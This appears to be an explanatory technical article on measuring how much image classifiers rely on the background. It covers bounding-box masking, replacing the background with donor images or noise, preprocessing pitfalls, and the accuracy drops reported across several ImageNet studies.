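# Testing whether image classifiers rely on background by keeping the object's bounding box and replacing or noising the rest

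## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on the background?

An image classifier is a program that labels what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of photographs that people have labelled. A photograph of a cow may also include grass, a fence and sky, and the network receives those pixels too. A classifier relies on the background when these surroundings help determine the label it outputs. Researchers test for this by keeping the object's pixels, changing everything around them, and counting how many more labels the classifier gets wrong.

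Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) illustrate this concern in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with two photographs, one of a cow in a pasture and one of a cow on a beach. They ran both through Clarifai's commercial image tagger. The top five tags for the pasture photograph included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For the beach photograph, "cow" was not among the top five tags, which were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

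### From scores to accuracy

Clarifai's tagger can attach many tags to one picture. Most classifiers in this literature have to commit to a single class. The network computes one number per class, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities add up to one, and the class with the largest is the prediction.

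Researchers usually train and test image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its standard version has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, which are used for testing. The photographs come from Flickr and search engines, and each has one label, verified by paid online workers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's prediction matches that label.

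In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) say that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. The best model they tested, EVA-02, reaches 91.3% on the original labels. They also re-annotated the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% of the images had no object from any ImageNet class. So the "background" of a labelled object can contain a second object that is also a correct answer, and a classifier that names it is marked wrong under the original labels.

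ImageNet also comes with bounding boxes. A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that holds every visible part of an object. Workers drew boxes on all 50,000 validation images and about 40% of the training images. The organisers introduced the boxes in 2011 for a task that required algorithms to locate the object as well as name it. They wanted to evaluate whether algorithms learn the object "rather than its image context". In a box-based test, the foreground is the pixels inside the box and the background is the pixels outside it. In the average class, a single object fills 35.8% of the image, so much of the image can be background.

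### Why training rewards the background, and why ordinary tests miss it

Objects in photographs tend to appear in particular settings, such as fish in water, trucks on roads, cows in pastures and camels in deserts. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) reports that in COCO, another large photograph collection, the sea appears in 2% of truck pictures and buildings appear in 37% of airplane pictures.

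Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, commonly −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss depends only on p, not on which pixels produced it. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model can improve by using any correlation between images and labels that carries over to new data.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly the background can influence a classifier. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The animal's shape, as far as the network can detect it, also indicates the correct animal 95% of the time, and the two cues fail independently. We then swap grass and sand under every animal and test the network again.

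| What the network uses | Average loss | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, ground swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.20 | 95% | 95% |
| Ground only | 0.20 | 95% | 5% |
| Both, with equal weight | 0.08 | 95% | 50% |

Using both cues cuts the loss by more than half, because the network can be far more confident when they agree. Training therefore favours the network that uses both. Accuracy doesn't improve here, because when two equally good cues disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so all three networks score 95% on an ordinary test.

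An ordinary test has this blind spot whenever its photographs show objects against the same kinds of background as the training photographs. This is roughly true of ImageNet, whose organisers gathered the validation images by the same strategy as the training images. Beery and colleagues tested a classifier on backgrounds it hadn't seen in training. They used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, so the background at each location hardly changes. After training at ten locations, the classifier got 19% of the animals wrong on new days at those locations and 41% wrong at new locations.

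The scenery probably doesn't fully explain the higher error rate at new locations. Cropping the pictures to the animals' bounding boxes lowered the errors, but the rate was still 20% at new locations, compared with 8% at familiar ones. Light and camera angle also change with the location, and they affect how the animal looks inside the box.

### Holding the object fixed

The two cow photographs are weak evidence that the classifier relies on the background, because they show different cows, which may also differ in size, pose and lighting. Any of these differences could explain why the classifier didn't tag the cow on the beach.

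The test keeps every pixel inside the cow's bounding box in the pasture photograph and replaces the rest with a picture of a beach or with random noise. If the predicted label changes, the cow cannot be the cause, because its pixels are the same. Over a whole test set, the result is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the unmodified images minus accuracy on the modified ones, in percentage points.

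The drop in accuracy is a net figure. Say a classifier labels 80 of 100 cows correctly in their own fields. When the same cows are placed on beaches, it gets 15 of those 80 wrong but correctly labels 5 that it had missed before. Accuracy drops by 10 points, although 20 images changed between right and wrong. Some backgrounds also change the probabilities without changing the prediction. If the probability of "cow" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other class exceeds 0.3, top-1 accuracy stays the same.

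### Information, influence and need

"The classifier relies on the background" can mean at least three things: the background carries information about the label (information), changing the background changes the classifier's output (influence), or the classifier cannot get the label right without the background (need). People often confuse these meanings, but each takes a different experiment to test.

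A photograph's background can contain information about the object's class whether or not a given classifier uses it. Training a new network on photographs with the objects removed is a way to measure that information. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) blacked out the objects' bounding boxes in ImageNet photographs and trained AlexNet, an early neural network, on what remained. It reached 14.41% top-1 accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and beat human volunteers on a simplified version of the task.

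An AlexNet that had trained on whole photographs managed only 3.83% on the same blacked-out images. So a pasture can be informative about cows while an ordinary classifier extracts much less of that information. (The ordinary network had also never trained on pictures with black rectangles in them, which may account for part of its low score.)

The swapped-background test directly measures influence. Li pasted the same 100 trucks onto plain grey and onto eight kinds of scenery, and averaged the results over 20 ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy was about half a point lower on sky than on grey, and 21 points lower on sea. The grey background has no road either, so a missing road cannot explain the 21-point drop. Something in the sea pictures pushed the classifiers towards other labels.

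That is a different mechanism from losing a helpful cue, and a drop in accuracy alone does not distinguish between the two. Rarity does not explain everything either. Airplanes scored 51 points lower in front of buildings than against grey, the worst result of all, although that combination is fairly common in COCO.

The strongest of the three claims is that a classifier needs the background. This has to be checked for each image, by testing whether the classifier gets the whole photograph right but fails once the background no longer helps. Xiao and colleagues did this on ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, and concluded that their standard classifiers needed the background for about 35% of the images. However, they replaced each background with one from a randomly chosen class, which can also mislead the classifier, so 35% is probably too high for need in the strict sense. The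 figure is also more a property of the classifier than of the photographs, since a network they trained on shuffled backgrounds needed the backgrounds much less.

The background can influence a classifier's label even when the classifier doesn't need it to label the object correctly. For example, a classifier might label the pasture cow correctly on plain grey but mislabel it on a beach. A background can also change the label without carrying any information about the object, as random noise around the cow can do.

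Accuracy also doesn't explain why a classifier gave a particular label. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by blocking groups of image patches in turn and measuring how much the match with the label weakened. In one photograph, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird, mostly from the water around it. It mislabeled a jaguar as a cheetah in another, even though the patches that mattered most were on the animal.

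By this method, only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet came from the background. Yet accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average when an image-editing model put objects from 33 classes into new settings. Both figures can be right because the background usually matches the label in ordinary photographs, so it causes few errors there and more when it doesn't match. Some of the fall may also come from the editing, if it altered the objects.

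### Is using context a fault?

People use context too, especially when an object is small. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers a picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to name the object at a marked spot. The volunteers saw either the whole scene or only the inside of the bounding box. For the smallest objects, 16 to 32 pixels across in an image more than a thousand pixels wide, accuracy was 4.7 times as high with the whole scene as with the box alone. For the largest, it was only 1.1 times as high. A cow that appears as a brown smudge on a far hillside is recognizable mainly because of the hillside. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that when an object is blurred or distorted, a classifier may have only the background to go on.

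ImageNet contains many objects that are hard to recognise without their surroundings. Volkov and colleagues cropped every object they had annotated to its bounding box, and EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on the crops. It scored 80.6% on crops of only the largest object in each image, so much of the loss comes from small or secondary objects. Their annotators had stopped trying to label every tiny object because people could recognise some of them only from context.

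Relying on the background is a problem when objects appear in unexpected places. A farmer who wants a camera to find stray cattle needs it to work where cattle don't belong, such as on a beach. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cattle will fail there, even if it has a good test score.

Experiments suggest that people make this mistake too, and they seem to differ from classifiers only in degree. When Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into scenes where they did not belong, volunteers did worse than with no scene at all. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) enlarged objects to two, three or four times their proper size relative to the scene. Accuracy fell, even though bigger objects are normally easier to recognise.

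The disagreement is partly about what "fault" means. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers that call some correlation spurious and found four reasons for objecting to it. The most common, in 44% of the papers, is that the correlation will not hold on new data. The other reasons are that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it does harm (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%).

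These grounds can lead to different judgments of the same classifier, such as one that uses grass to recognize a cow. Using grass fails on relevance because grass is not part of the cow, but it passes on human-likeness because people use it too. Whether the cue holds on new data depends on where the new photographs come from, which papers seldom specify.

Bell and Wang also discuss an ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a kind of fish, in which an angler holds up his catch. ImageNet has no class for anglers, so the man counts as background, even though he was probably the photographer's main subject.

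Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, propose a narrower standard. They accept that context is often useful, and call a background feature harmful only when it triggers the label by itself, without the object. Networks appear to fail even this standard on some ImageNet classes. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports that, for these classes, networks still detect the class in the background nearly every time the object is covered. They detect "basketball" from the players and the court, and "bearskin", a tall military hat, from the uniforms.

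Covering an object leaves a patch, though, and the patch itself can change the prediction. In one photograph of a web with the spider painted out, the network correctly classified the background as "spider web". Putting the covering patch back changed the prediction to "garden spider", even though there was no spider underneath.

Lynch and colleagues' standard seems about right when a classifier labels an empty pasture "cow", but it does not cover a cow on a beach that the classifier fails to label. The complaint in that case has to be that the background outweighed good evidence from the object. How good that evidence was depends heavily on the object's size, but a box-preserving test counts a lost label the same way whether the cow filled half the frame or twenty pixels.

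## How is a test set with corrupted backgrounds built from bounding boxes?

A program builds the test set by changing a copy of each photograph outside its bounding box. Most ImageNet classifiers take a square input, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, so the program also has to follow each box through resizing and cropping. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Read the photograph's boxes and rescale their coordinates to the size of the image file.
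2. Resize the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cut out the central 224 by 224 square. Scale and shift the box coordinates to match.
3. Make a mask m of the same size as the square, with the value 1 at every pixel inside a box and 0 everywhere else.
4. Discard the photograph if the object is too small, too large or mostly outside the square.
5. Make a filler image b, also 224 by 224.
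6. Combine the cropped photograph x with the filler: x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·b.
7. Run the classifier on every x and every x′, and subtract the second accuracy from the first.

Step 6 multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the box, m is 1, so the formula gives 1·x + 0·b, which is the original pixel. Outside the box, m is 0, so the pixel comes from b. The same formula works with a segmentation mask, which follows the object's outline. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the mask version as the simplest way to put an object on a new background.

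### Reading the boxes

Most tests use the ImageNet validation images, which all have bounding boxes. Russakovsky and colleagues count 64,058 boxes on these 50,000 images, because each instance of the object gets its own box, so a photograph of three dogs has three. One worker drew each box, a second checked that it was tight, and a third checked that every instance had a box.

Bounding boxes on training images matter for training a network on modified pictures. Zhu and colleagues found 544,539 training images with a box, while Russakovsky and colleagues report 523,966. Both counts are for the 2012 version of the dataset, so they may differ because the two groups used different annotation files.

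According to ImageNet's *Download the Object Bounding Boxes*, bounding-box coordinates refer to the image at the size the annotator saw, which can differ from the size of the downloaded file. The annotation file records the width and height of the annotator's version. If it lists a width of 500 pixels and the downloaded image is 1,000 pixels wide, the program must double every horizontal coordinate. Otherwise, it will keep the wrong part of the image without producing an error message.

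A few boxes are also malformed. According to a comment in a box-reading script on the code-checking site Code Climate, some extend past the edge of the image, some lie entirely outside it, and some have a minimum coordinate larger than their maximum. The program should swap reversed coordinates, trim boxes at the image edge, and discard any box with no area left.

When a photograph has several boxes, the mask should cover their union, meaning every pixel in at least one box. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* uses this rule. The smallest rectangle that encloses all the boxes can keep far more background. If two dogs, each in a box of 100 by 100 pixels, sit in opposite corners of a 400 by 300 photograph, the union covers 17% of the picture, while the enclosing rectangle covers all of it and leaves nothing to replace. Zhu and colleagues cropped their object pictures to the enclosing rectangle,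 but then blacked out everything between the boxes.

### Following a box through the crop

A photograph might be 500 pixels wide and 375 high, with a box from (150, 75) to (350, 300), counting from the top left corner. To shrink the shorter side from 375 to 256 pixels, the program multiplies the image dimensions and box coordinates by about 0.683, which makes the width 341 pixels. It then crops the image to the central 224-pixel square by removing 58 columns on the left, 59 on the right, and 16 rows each at the top and bottom. To match the crop, it subtracts 58 from the box's scaled horizontal coordinates and 16 from its vertical ones.

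| Stage | Image | Box corners | Box size | Box as share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 × 375 | (150, 75) to (350, 300) | 200 × 225 | 24% |
| Resized | 341 × 256 | (102.3, 51.2) to (238.7, 204.8) | 136.4 × 153.6 | 24% |
| Cropped | 224 × 224 | (44.3, 35.2) to (180.7, 188.8) | 136.4 × 153.6 | 42% |
| Rounded to whole pixels | 224 × 224 | (44, 35) to (181, 189) | 137 × 154 | 42% |

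The crop removes only background, so the object grows from a quarter of the photograph to about 42% of the square that the classifier receives. The filler covers the remaining area, about 58%.

An object near the edge of the photograph has the opposite problem, because the crop can remove much of it. In the same picture, a box from (0, 100) to (150, 250) loses its left 85 columns, which is 57% of its area. The classifier might get the picture wrong even with the original background, because it receives less than half of the object.

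A program can also draw the mask at the photograph's original size and resize the two together, which avoids calculating the box's new corners. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* does this with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which gives each new pixel the value of the closest old one, so the mask still contains only zeros and ones. Smoother methods average neighbouring pixels, which can produce mask values such as 0.5 at the edge of the box and blend the object with the filler there.

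For a similar reason, it is safer to fill the background after cropping and resizing. If the program fills first, resizing mixes some filler into the outermost pixels of the box, so the test no longer preserves the box exactly. Resizing also weakens noise. Halving an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 reaches the classifier as 0.1. The drawback of filling last is that the finished images only suit classifiers with a 224-pixel input, and any other size requires a new set.

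### What to put outside the box

The simplest filler is a flat colour. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tried white, green, yellow and grey. Black is also common, and programmers usually describe it as setting the pixels to zero. That description can be ambiguous because the program normalises each picture before it enters the network, subtracting each colour channel's average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. Setting pixels to zero before this step makes them black, but doing so afterwards gives them the average colour of the training images, which for ImageNet is a dull grey.

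Sehwag and colleagues also used textures, which are pictures of a pattern or a surface. A texture has fine detail, as most real backgrounds do, but doesn't show a place where the object might belong.

In image replacement, the filler is another photograph, called the donor. For each object, the program picks a donor at random from photographs that have been resized and cropped in the same way as the original. This is easy, but a donor from ImageNet normally has an object of its own. If the program pastes a box with a cow over a photograph of a tractor, part of the tractor may remain visible, and "tractor" is then a reasonable answer. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found in *Corner Cases* that most ImageNet objects are near the centre, so a central box will often hide part of the donor's object, though how much depends on the sizes of the box and that object.

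Researchers have removed the donor's object in several ways. Xiao and colleagues find the largest rectangular strip of the donor outside the object's bounding box, repeat it until it covers a whole image, and use this tiling to fill the hole left by the object. The result looks crude, but they chose it over inpainting, in which a neural network generates a plausible continuation of the scene, because the network might add new cues. They give the example of a flower with a missing piece, which the network could fill with an insect.

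Fatima and colleagues accept that risk to get more natural pictures. They use a network called Segment Anything to outline the object in each box, then fill in the outlined area with LaMa, an inpainting network. This removes the object but keeps the scenery in the corners of its box.

A third option is to use pictures of scenes, rather than of objects, as donors. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) places objects on one of ten scenes: forest, jungle, lake, underwater, mountain range, tundra, desert, beach, sky and city. So few scenes are easy to inspect and share, but each appears behind roughly a tenth of the objects, so one unusual scene can noticeably change the overall result. The paper's standard classifier, for example, labelled a jay on the beach "sea lion". A pool of thousands of photographs averages out such quirks.

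A randomly chosen donor sometimes comes from the object's own class, and the resulting picture keeps some of the cue that the test is supposed to remove. With 1,000 equally likely classes, this happens about once in a thousand draws, which hardly matters. In ImageNet-9, a draw from all nine classes would give about 11% of the objects a background from their own class. A researcher can avoid this by excluding the object's class from the draw.

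Test builders can also choose the donor's class. Xiao and colleagues made one version in which every background comes from the next class on their list, so all objects of one class have backgrounds from the same wrong class. In another, the background comes from a different photograph of the object's own class, which helps separate the effect of the new scenery from the effect of cutting and pasting.

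To build a deliberately hard version, Fatima and colleagues first ran a classifier on photographs with the objects painted out. They took donor backgrounds from classes that the classifier still recognised, such as volleyball, gondola and snorkel, and objects from classes that it could rarely name without the object, mostly dog breeds. The accuracy drops on these pairings are closer to a worst case than an average, so they aren't comparable with drops from random donors.

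### Replacing with noise and adding noise

Gaussian noise can either take the place of the background or go on top of it. Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and let z be a fresh random number for each pixel and colour channel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two versions are:

Noise replacement: x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·clip(μ + σ·z)

Additive noise: x′ = clip(x + (1 − m)·σ·z)

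Here μ is the average brightness of the noise, σ is its standard deviation, and "clip" changes any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. If a background pixel has the value 0.8, μ is 0.5, and σ·z is −0.3, additive noise gives 0.5 and replacement gives 0.2. If σ·z is 0.4 instead, additive noise gives 1.2, which clipping reduces to 1, and replacement gives 0.9.

The original value of 0.8 affects only the additive results. Additive noise makes the background harder to see but doesn't remove it, so averaging many copies of a photograph with added noise would roughly recover the scene. Replacing the background with noise does remove it, so averaging many of those copies would give plain grey.

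When noise replaces the background, setting μ = 0 makes half of the random values negative. Clipping turns these black, which leaves a dark field with bright specks. Formby and colleagues instead match the noise to each photograph by setting μ to the photograph's average value and σ to its standard deviation, because a blank patch makes the input very different from ordinary images. In a photograph with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, about 5% of the random values would fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and need clipping. Their formula includes the object in the average, so a dark object makes the noise around it slightly darker.

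A neural network produces their masks during training, and the masks are not boxes. Mask values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so some pixels are part photograph and part noise. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) uses noise more simply, putting handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing on white noise and leaving the objects clean. This is easy because the original images have plain backgrounds, so the object's outline is clear.

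*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) uses the additive formula with segmentation masks instead of boxes. It tests seven values of σ, equally spaced from 30/255 to 210/255, and draws new noise ten times for each photograph at each level. With about 5,000 test photographs, this gives about 350,000 noisy backgrounds per classifier.

At the strongest of these levels, clipping sets a mid-grey value of 0.5 to exactly 0 or 1 about 54% of the time. Doubling σ from there would not double the corruption, because most values would already be clipped. Very bright and very dark backgrounds reach the limits at a lower σ than grey ones.

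The values of σ are written as fractions of 255 because images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A σ of 60 on that scale is 60/255, or about 0.235, on the scale from 0 to 1. After normalisation it would be about 1.03 for the red channel, whose standard deviation in ImageNet is about 0.229.

Confusing these scales can make a comparison invalid. Suppose one team adds noise with σ = 0.235 before normalisation, and another adds noise with σ = 0.235 afterwards. The second team's noise has a σ of about 14 on the 0–255 scale, instead of 60. Its classifiers would seem much less sensitive to the background only because the noise is more than four times weaker.

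To add noise to whole images, *ConwayNet* (2026) scales the pixels to the range from 0 to 1, adds the noise, clips the result, rounds it down to one of the 256 values that an image file can hold, and then normalises. The same order works for noise added only outside a bounding box. *ConwayNet* uses nine values of σ from 0.08 to 1.20, while Moayeri and colleagues stop at 0.82.

### Which photographs to leave out

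Before testing, most researchers remove photographs that are of little use for measuring background reliance. Sehwag and colleagues keep only those in which the object takes up between 5% and 70% of the image. Below 5%, as with ping-pong balls, most networks failed when given only the object but still succeeded when given only the background. Above 70%, so little background remains that changing it is unlikely to alter the label. The two limits leave 31,801 of the 50,000 validation images, or 64%.

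An image can pass or fail a limit such as 70% depending on whether the researcher measures the object before or after cropping. In a 500 by 375 photograph, the crop keeps only about 57% of the area, so a central box that covers 41% of the photograph covers 71% of the crop. Measuring after cropping is better because the classifier receives only the crop. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* applies its own size limit after cropping in tests on the COCO collection, where it ignores any object that covers less than 1% of the cropped square.

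Xiao and colleagues have more filters, partly because they also need clean outlines and clean backgrounds:

- Each photograph must have exactly one box. This avoids the question of how to combine boxes, and they say that most photographs with boxes pass.
- The crop must remove less than half of the box, so that enough of the object remains to recognise. Almost all photographs pass this too, but the off-centre box above would not.
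- For pictures that show only the background, the box may cover at most 90% of the image. Otherwise the picture would be little more than a black rectangle.
- In the test set, people looked through the results and removed bad outlines, as well as backgrounds that still contained an object of the class, such as a second dog without a box.

The last filter is the hardest to repeat, since it depends on individual judgement. Publishing the list of images that survived solves the problem.

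Zhu and colleagues discarded training images with less than 50% background, which left 289,031 of the 544,539, but kept all 50,000 test images. Their background test therefore includes some pictures that are almost entirely black. No classifier could do well on those, so their network's 14.41% accuracy on backgrounds alone would probably have been higher with a filter like the one Sehwag and colleagues used.

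Filtering also changes the starting accuracy. ResNet-18, a fairly small network, scores 74.3% on the unmodified photographs that Sehwag and colleagues kept, while a ResNet-18 that Formby and colleagues tested on ImageNet without this filter scores 70.22%. The two networks may differ in other ways, but photographs with very small objects are harder to classify, so removing them should raise the score. If ResNet-18 scored 50% on the filtered, modified images, subtracting that from 70.22% would give a drop of about 20 points. The correct drop is about 24 points, because the starting accuracy should come from the same filtered photographs.

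The result also applies only to the kind of photograph that remains. An accuracy drop measured on objects that fill 5% to 70% of the image is not an estimate for all of ImageNet, and there is no simple way to convert it into one.

### How the published versions differ

This test has no standard version, and several of the best-known datasets do not strictly preserve the bounding box.

| Study | What stays of the original | What goes elsewhere |
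|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Object region, from the boxes | White, flat colours, textures or noise |
| Xiao and colleagues, mixed versions | Object outline | Tiled background from the same, a random or the next class |
| Fatima and colleagues | Box contents, resized and moved | Inpainted background, its own or a random one |
| Li and colleagues, *ImageNet-E* | Object outline | Background altered by an image generator |
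| Formby and colleagues, background swap | Object outline | One of ten scenes |
| Moayeri and colleagues | Object outline | Original background with added noise |

Xiao and colleagues use the boxes to guide GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. The resulting outline removes background that a box would keep, such as the grass between a cow's legs, so all else equal it should produce a larger drop in accuracy for the same classifier. GrabCut can also cut off part of the object by mistake. Fatima and colleagues tried automatic outlines too, but went back to boxes because the outlines of some objects were not good enough.

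They still change the object, however, by shrinking the contents of each box to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide, which they place in the centre or top right corner of the new background. The 137 by 154 box in the worked example would lose between a fifth and two thirds of its width or height and become slightly wider in proportion. Accuracy in this test falls partly because the object is smaller, so comparing two backgrounds with the object at the same size and position is more useful than comparing either with the original photograph.

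*ImageNet-E* differs most from simple pasting. To avoid the visible edges that pasting leaves, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and blend the object with its surroundings at every step. The model can make a background simpler or busier, but it doesn't necessarily change the location, such as from a field to a beach, so the dataset tests the effect of visual clutter more than that of an unexpected location. It covers only animals and starts from 4,352 images in 373 classes.

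ImageNet-9 also has coarser labels than ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 77.6% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 96.2% on the unmodified images of ImageNet-9. ImageNet-9 merges 116 kinds of dog into one class, so if a new background makes a network confuse a beagle with a basset, accuracy falls on ImageNet but not on ImageNet-9. A 10-point drop on ImageNet-9 is therefore a more serious failure than a 10-point drop on the full 1,000 classes.

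### What another researcher needs to know

Two teams can follow the same seven steps and get different drops. To make the test repeatable, a report should state:

- the annotation files, the filters, and the list of photographs that passed;
- the rule for several boxes, and whether the mask is a box or an outline;
- the donor pool, how the program picks from it, and whether it removed the donors' objects;
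- the random seed, which is the number that fixes the sequence of random choices;
- the order of resizing, cropping, filling and normalising, with the resizing method;
- for noise, whether it replaces the background or adds to it, with μ, σ, the pixel scale and the clipping.

The seed matters most when comparing classifiers. If every classifier receives the same cow on the same beach, a difference in their scores can't come from one of them getting easier backgrounds. A single seed could still give an unusual set of object and background pairings, so the test is worth repeating with several seeds to report how much the drop in score varies. If the finished images are published, anyone who only wants to test a new classifier doesn't need the seed.

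The images should be saved in a lossless format such as PNG. JPEG compresses pixels in small blocks, so a block that straddles the edge of the box would carry traces of the filler into the object. Before running any classifier, the program can subtract each original crop from its modified version and check that every pixel difference inside the box is exactly zero.

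## How much accuracy is lost when another picture fills the background, and does it matter which picture?

Standard ImageNet classifiers typically lose about 6 to 16 percentage points of top-1 accuracy when a randomly chosen photograph replaces the background, but they can lose most of their accuracy when someone chooses the background to cause errors. The choice of picture therefore matters a great deal, as does the number of pictures a researcher tries before reporting one.

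### White, textures and random photographs

Sehwag and colleagues compared plain white backgrounds with textured ones on VOC12 and Caltech101, two smaller collections of labelled photographs. Accuracy on VOC12 fell from 95% to 75% with white and to 46% with textures, while accuracy on Caltech101 fell from 94% to 85% with white and to 74% with textures. They do not specify whether they kept the object's bounding box or its outline for these two collections. On ImageNet, where they used bounding boxes, they describe a large drop that is smaller for more accurate networks, but they plot the results for 32 networks without listing the numbers.

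Both fillers remove the whole scene, so the textures themselves must lower accuracy somewhat, as with the trucks on the sea. Perhaps their edges obscure the object's outline, or they resemble something in another class. White isn't neutral either, because few ordinary photographs have a pure white background. Even the 20-point loss on VOC12 may therefore not come entirely from the missing scene.

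Li and colleagues used real photographs as filler. They kept each animal's segmentation mask, not its box, and took the new background from a random ImageNet picture. ResNet-50 fell from 92.69% to 79.35%, a drop of 13.34 points, so its error rate nearly tripled. Across the 14 standard networks in their main comparison, the drop ranged from 6.04 to 15.64 points. (Their editing process alone cost ResNet-50 1.97 points, so not all of its drop has to come from the new scenery.)

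Li and colleagues also put the animals on four patterns: leopard, stripes, a checkerboard and the "eight diagrams", a set of symbols from Chinese philosophy. ResNet-50 lost 35.52 points on leopard, 29.79 on stripes, 28.37 on the eight diagrams and 27.56 on the checkerboard. Each loss is at least twice the loss on random photographs, even though none of the patterns shows a place where a different animal might live. Leopard is an ImageNet class, so that pattern could push the network directly towards a wrong label. The other patterns probably cause errors less directly. One network labelled a goldfish on the eight diagrams "dishwasher", and the researchers suspect that it confused the symbols with dishes.

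The worst pattern also depends on the network. Li and colleagues tested eight versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently. Leopard was the worst pattern for three of them, the eight diagrams for four, and the checkerboard for one. A version trained on artistically restyled photographs lost 6.69 points less than the standard network on leopard, but 14.46 points more on the eight diagrams. A test with only one pattern could therefore rank either of these two networks first, depending on the pattern.

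Formby and colleagues also cut objects out along their outlines, but used their ten scenes as backgrounds. Their standard ResNet-18 scored 57.23% on the new pictures and 70.22% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which suggests a drop of about 13 points. This estimate is rough because they do not report the model's accuracy on the same photographs before the swap.

The true drop may be larger. The object outlines come from ImageNet-S, a collection of segmentation masks that Li and colleagues also used. ResNet-50 scored 88.12% on 10,919 unmodified photographs from that collection, compared with 77.6% on ImageNet as a whole. If the photographs with masks are easier than average, ResNet-18's accuracy before the backgrounds were replaced was probably above 70.22%.

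Formby and colleagues' own noise-masking network scored 69.76% on ordinary photographs without its mask and 68.02% with it. On the swapped pictures, it scored 57.31% without the mask and 59.97% with it. Its accuracy was therefore about 12 points lower on the swapped pictures without the mask and about 8 points lower with it, as one would expect if the mask hides some of the misleading background. Their examples of the standard network's errors include a roll of toilet tissue labelled "albatross" and a football helmet labelled "snowmobile".

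| Test | Part kept | New background | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues, VOC12 | Object region, type unspecified | White | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| Same | Same | Texture | 95% | 46% | 49 |
| Sehwag and colleagues, Caltech101 | Object region, type unspecified | White | 94% | 85% | 9 |
| Same | Same | Texture | 94% | 74% | 20 |
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Mask | Random ImageNet picture | 92.69% | 79.35% | 13.34 |
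| Same | Mask | Leopard pattern | 92.69% | 57.17% | 35.52 |
| Formby and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Mask | One of ten scenes | 70.22%, on all of ImageNet | 57.23% | About 13 |

The rows use different photographs, classes and networks, so the safest comparisons are between fillers within one test.

### Searching for a background that changes the label

Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that cause errors by combining ImageNet-9 objects, cut out along their GrabCut outlines, with backgrounds from photographs of other classes. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network output the background's class. This figure excludes other errors, such as outputting "reptile" for a bird on an insect's background.

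Random backgrounds reduce accuracy much less. A ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of photographs from the same nine classes scored 96.3% on the original pictures and 75.6% when each object was given one background from a random class.

Their results for insect backgrounds explain much of the gap between a quarter and 87.5%. The most effective insect background made this ResNet-50 output "insect" for 52% of the objects from other classes, and at least one insect background had this effect on 66.55% of them. The 87.5% figure also includes objects misclassified because of backgrounds from the other classes. The typical insect background was much weaker than the best one, because the distribution of success rates had a long tail.

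The share rises with the size of the search because each object needs only one success. Suppose every background has the same probability q of changing the label of a given object, independently of the others. If the researcher tries n backgrounds, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 2%, a single random background changes the label of one object in fifty, but for 87% of objects, a search through a hundred backgrounds finds at least one that changes the label. In practice, some objects are much easier to recognise than others. The last column of this table shows the case where half of the objects have q = 4% and the rest have q = 0, which also averages 2%.

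| Backgrounds tried per object | Share changed, all objects at 2% | Share changed, half at 4% and half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 450 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

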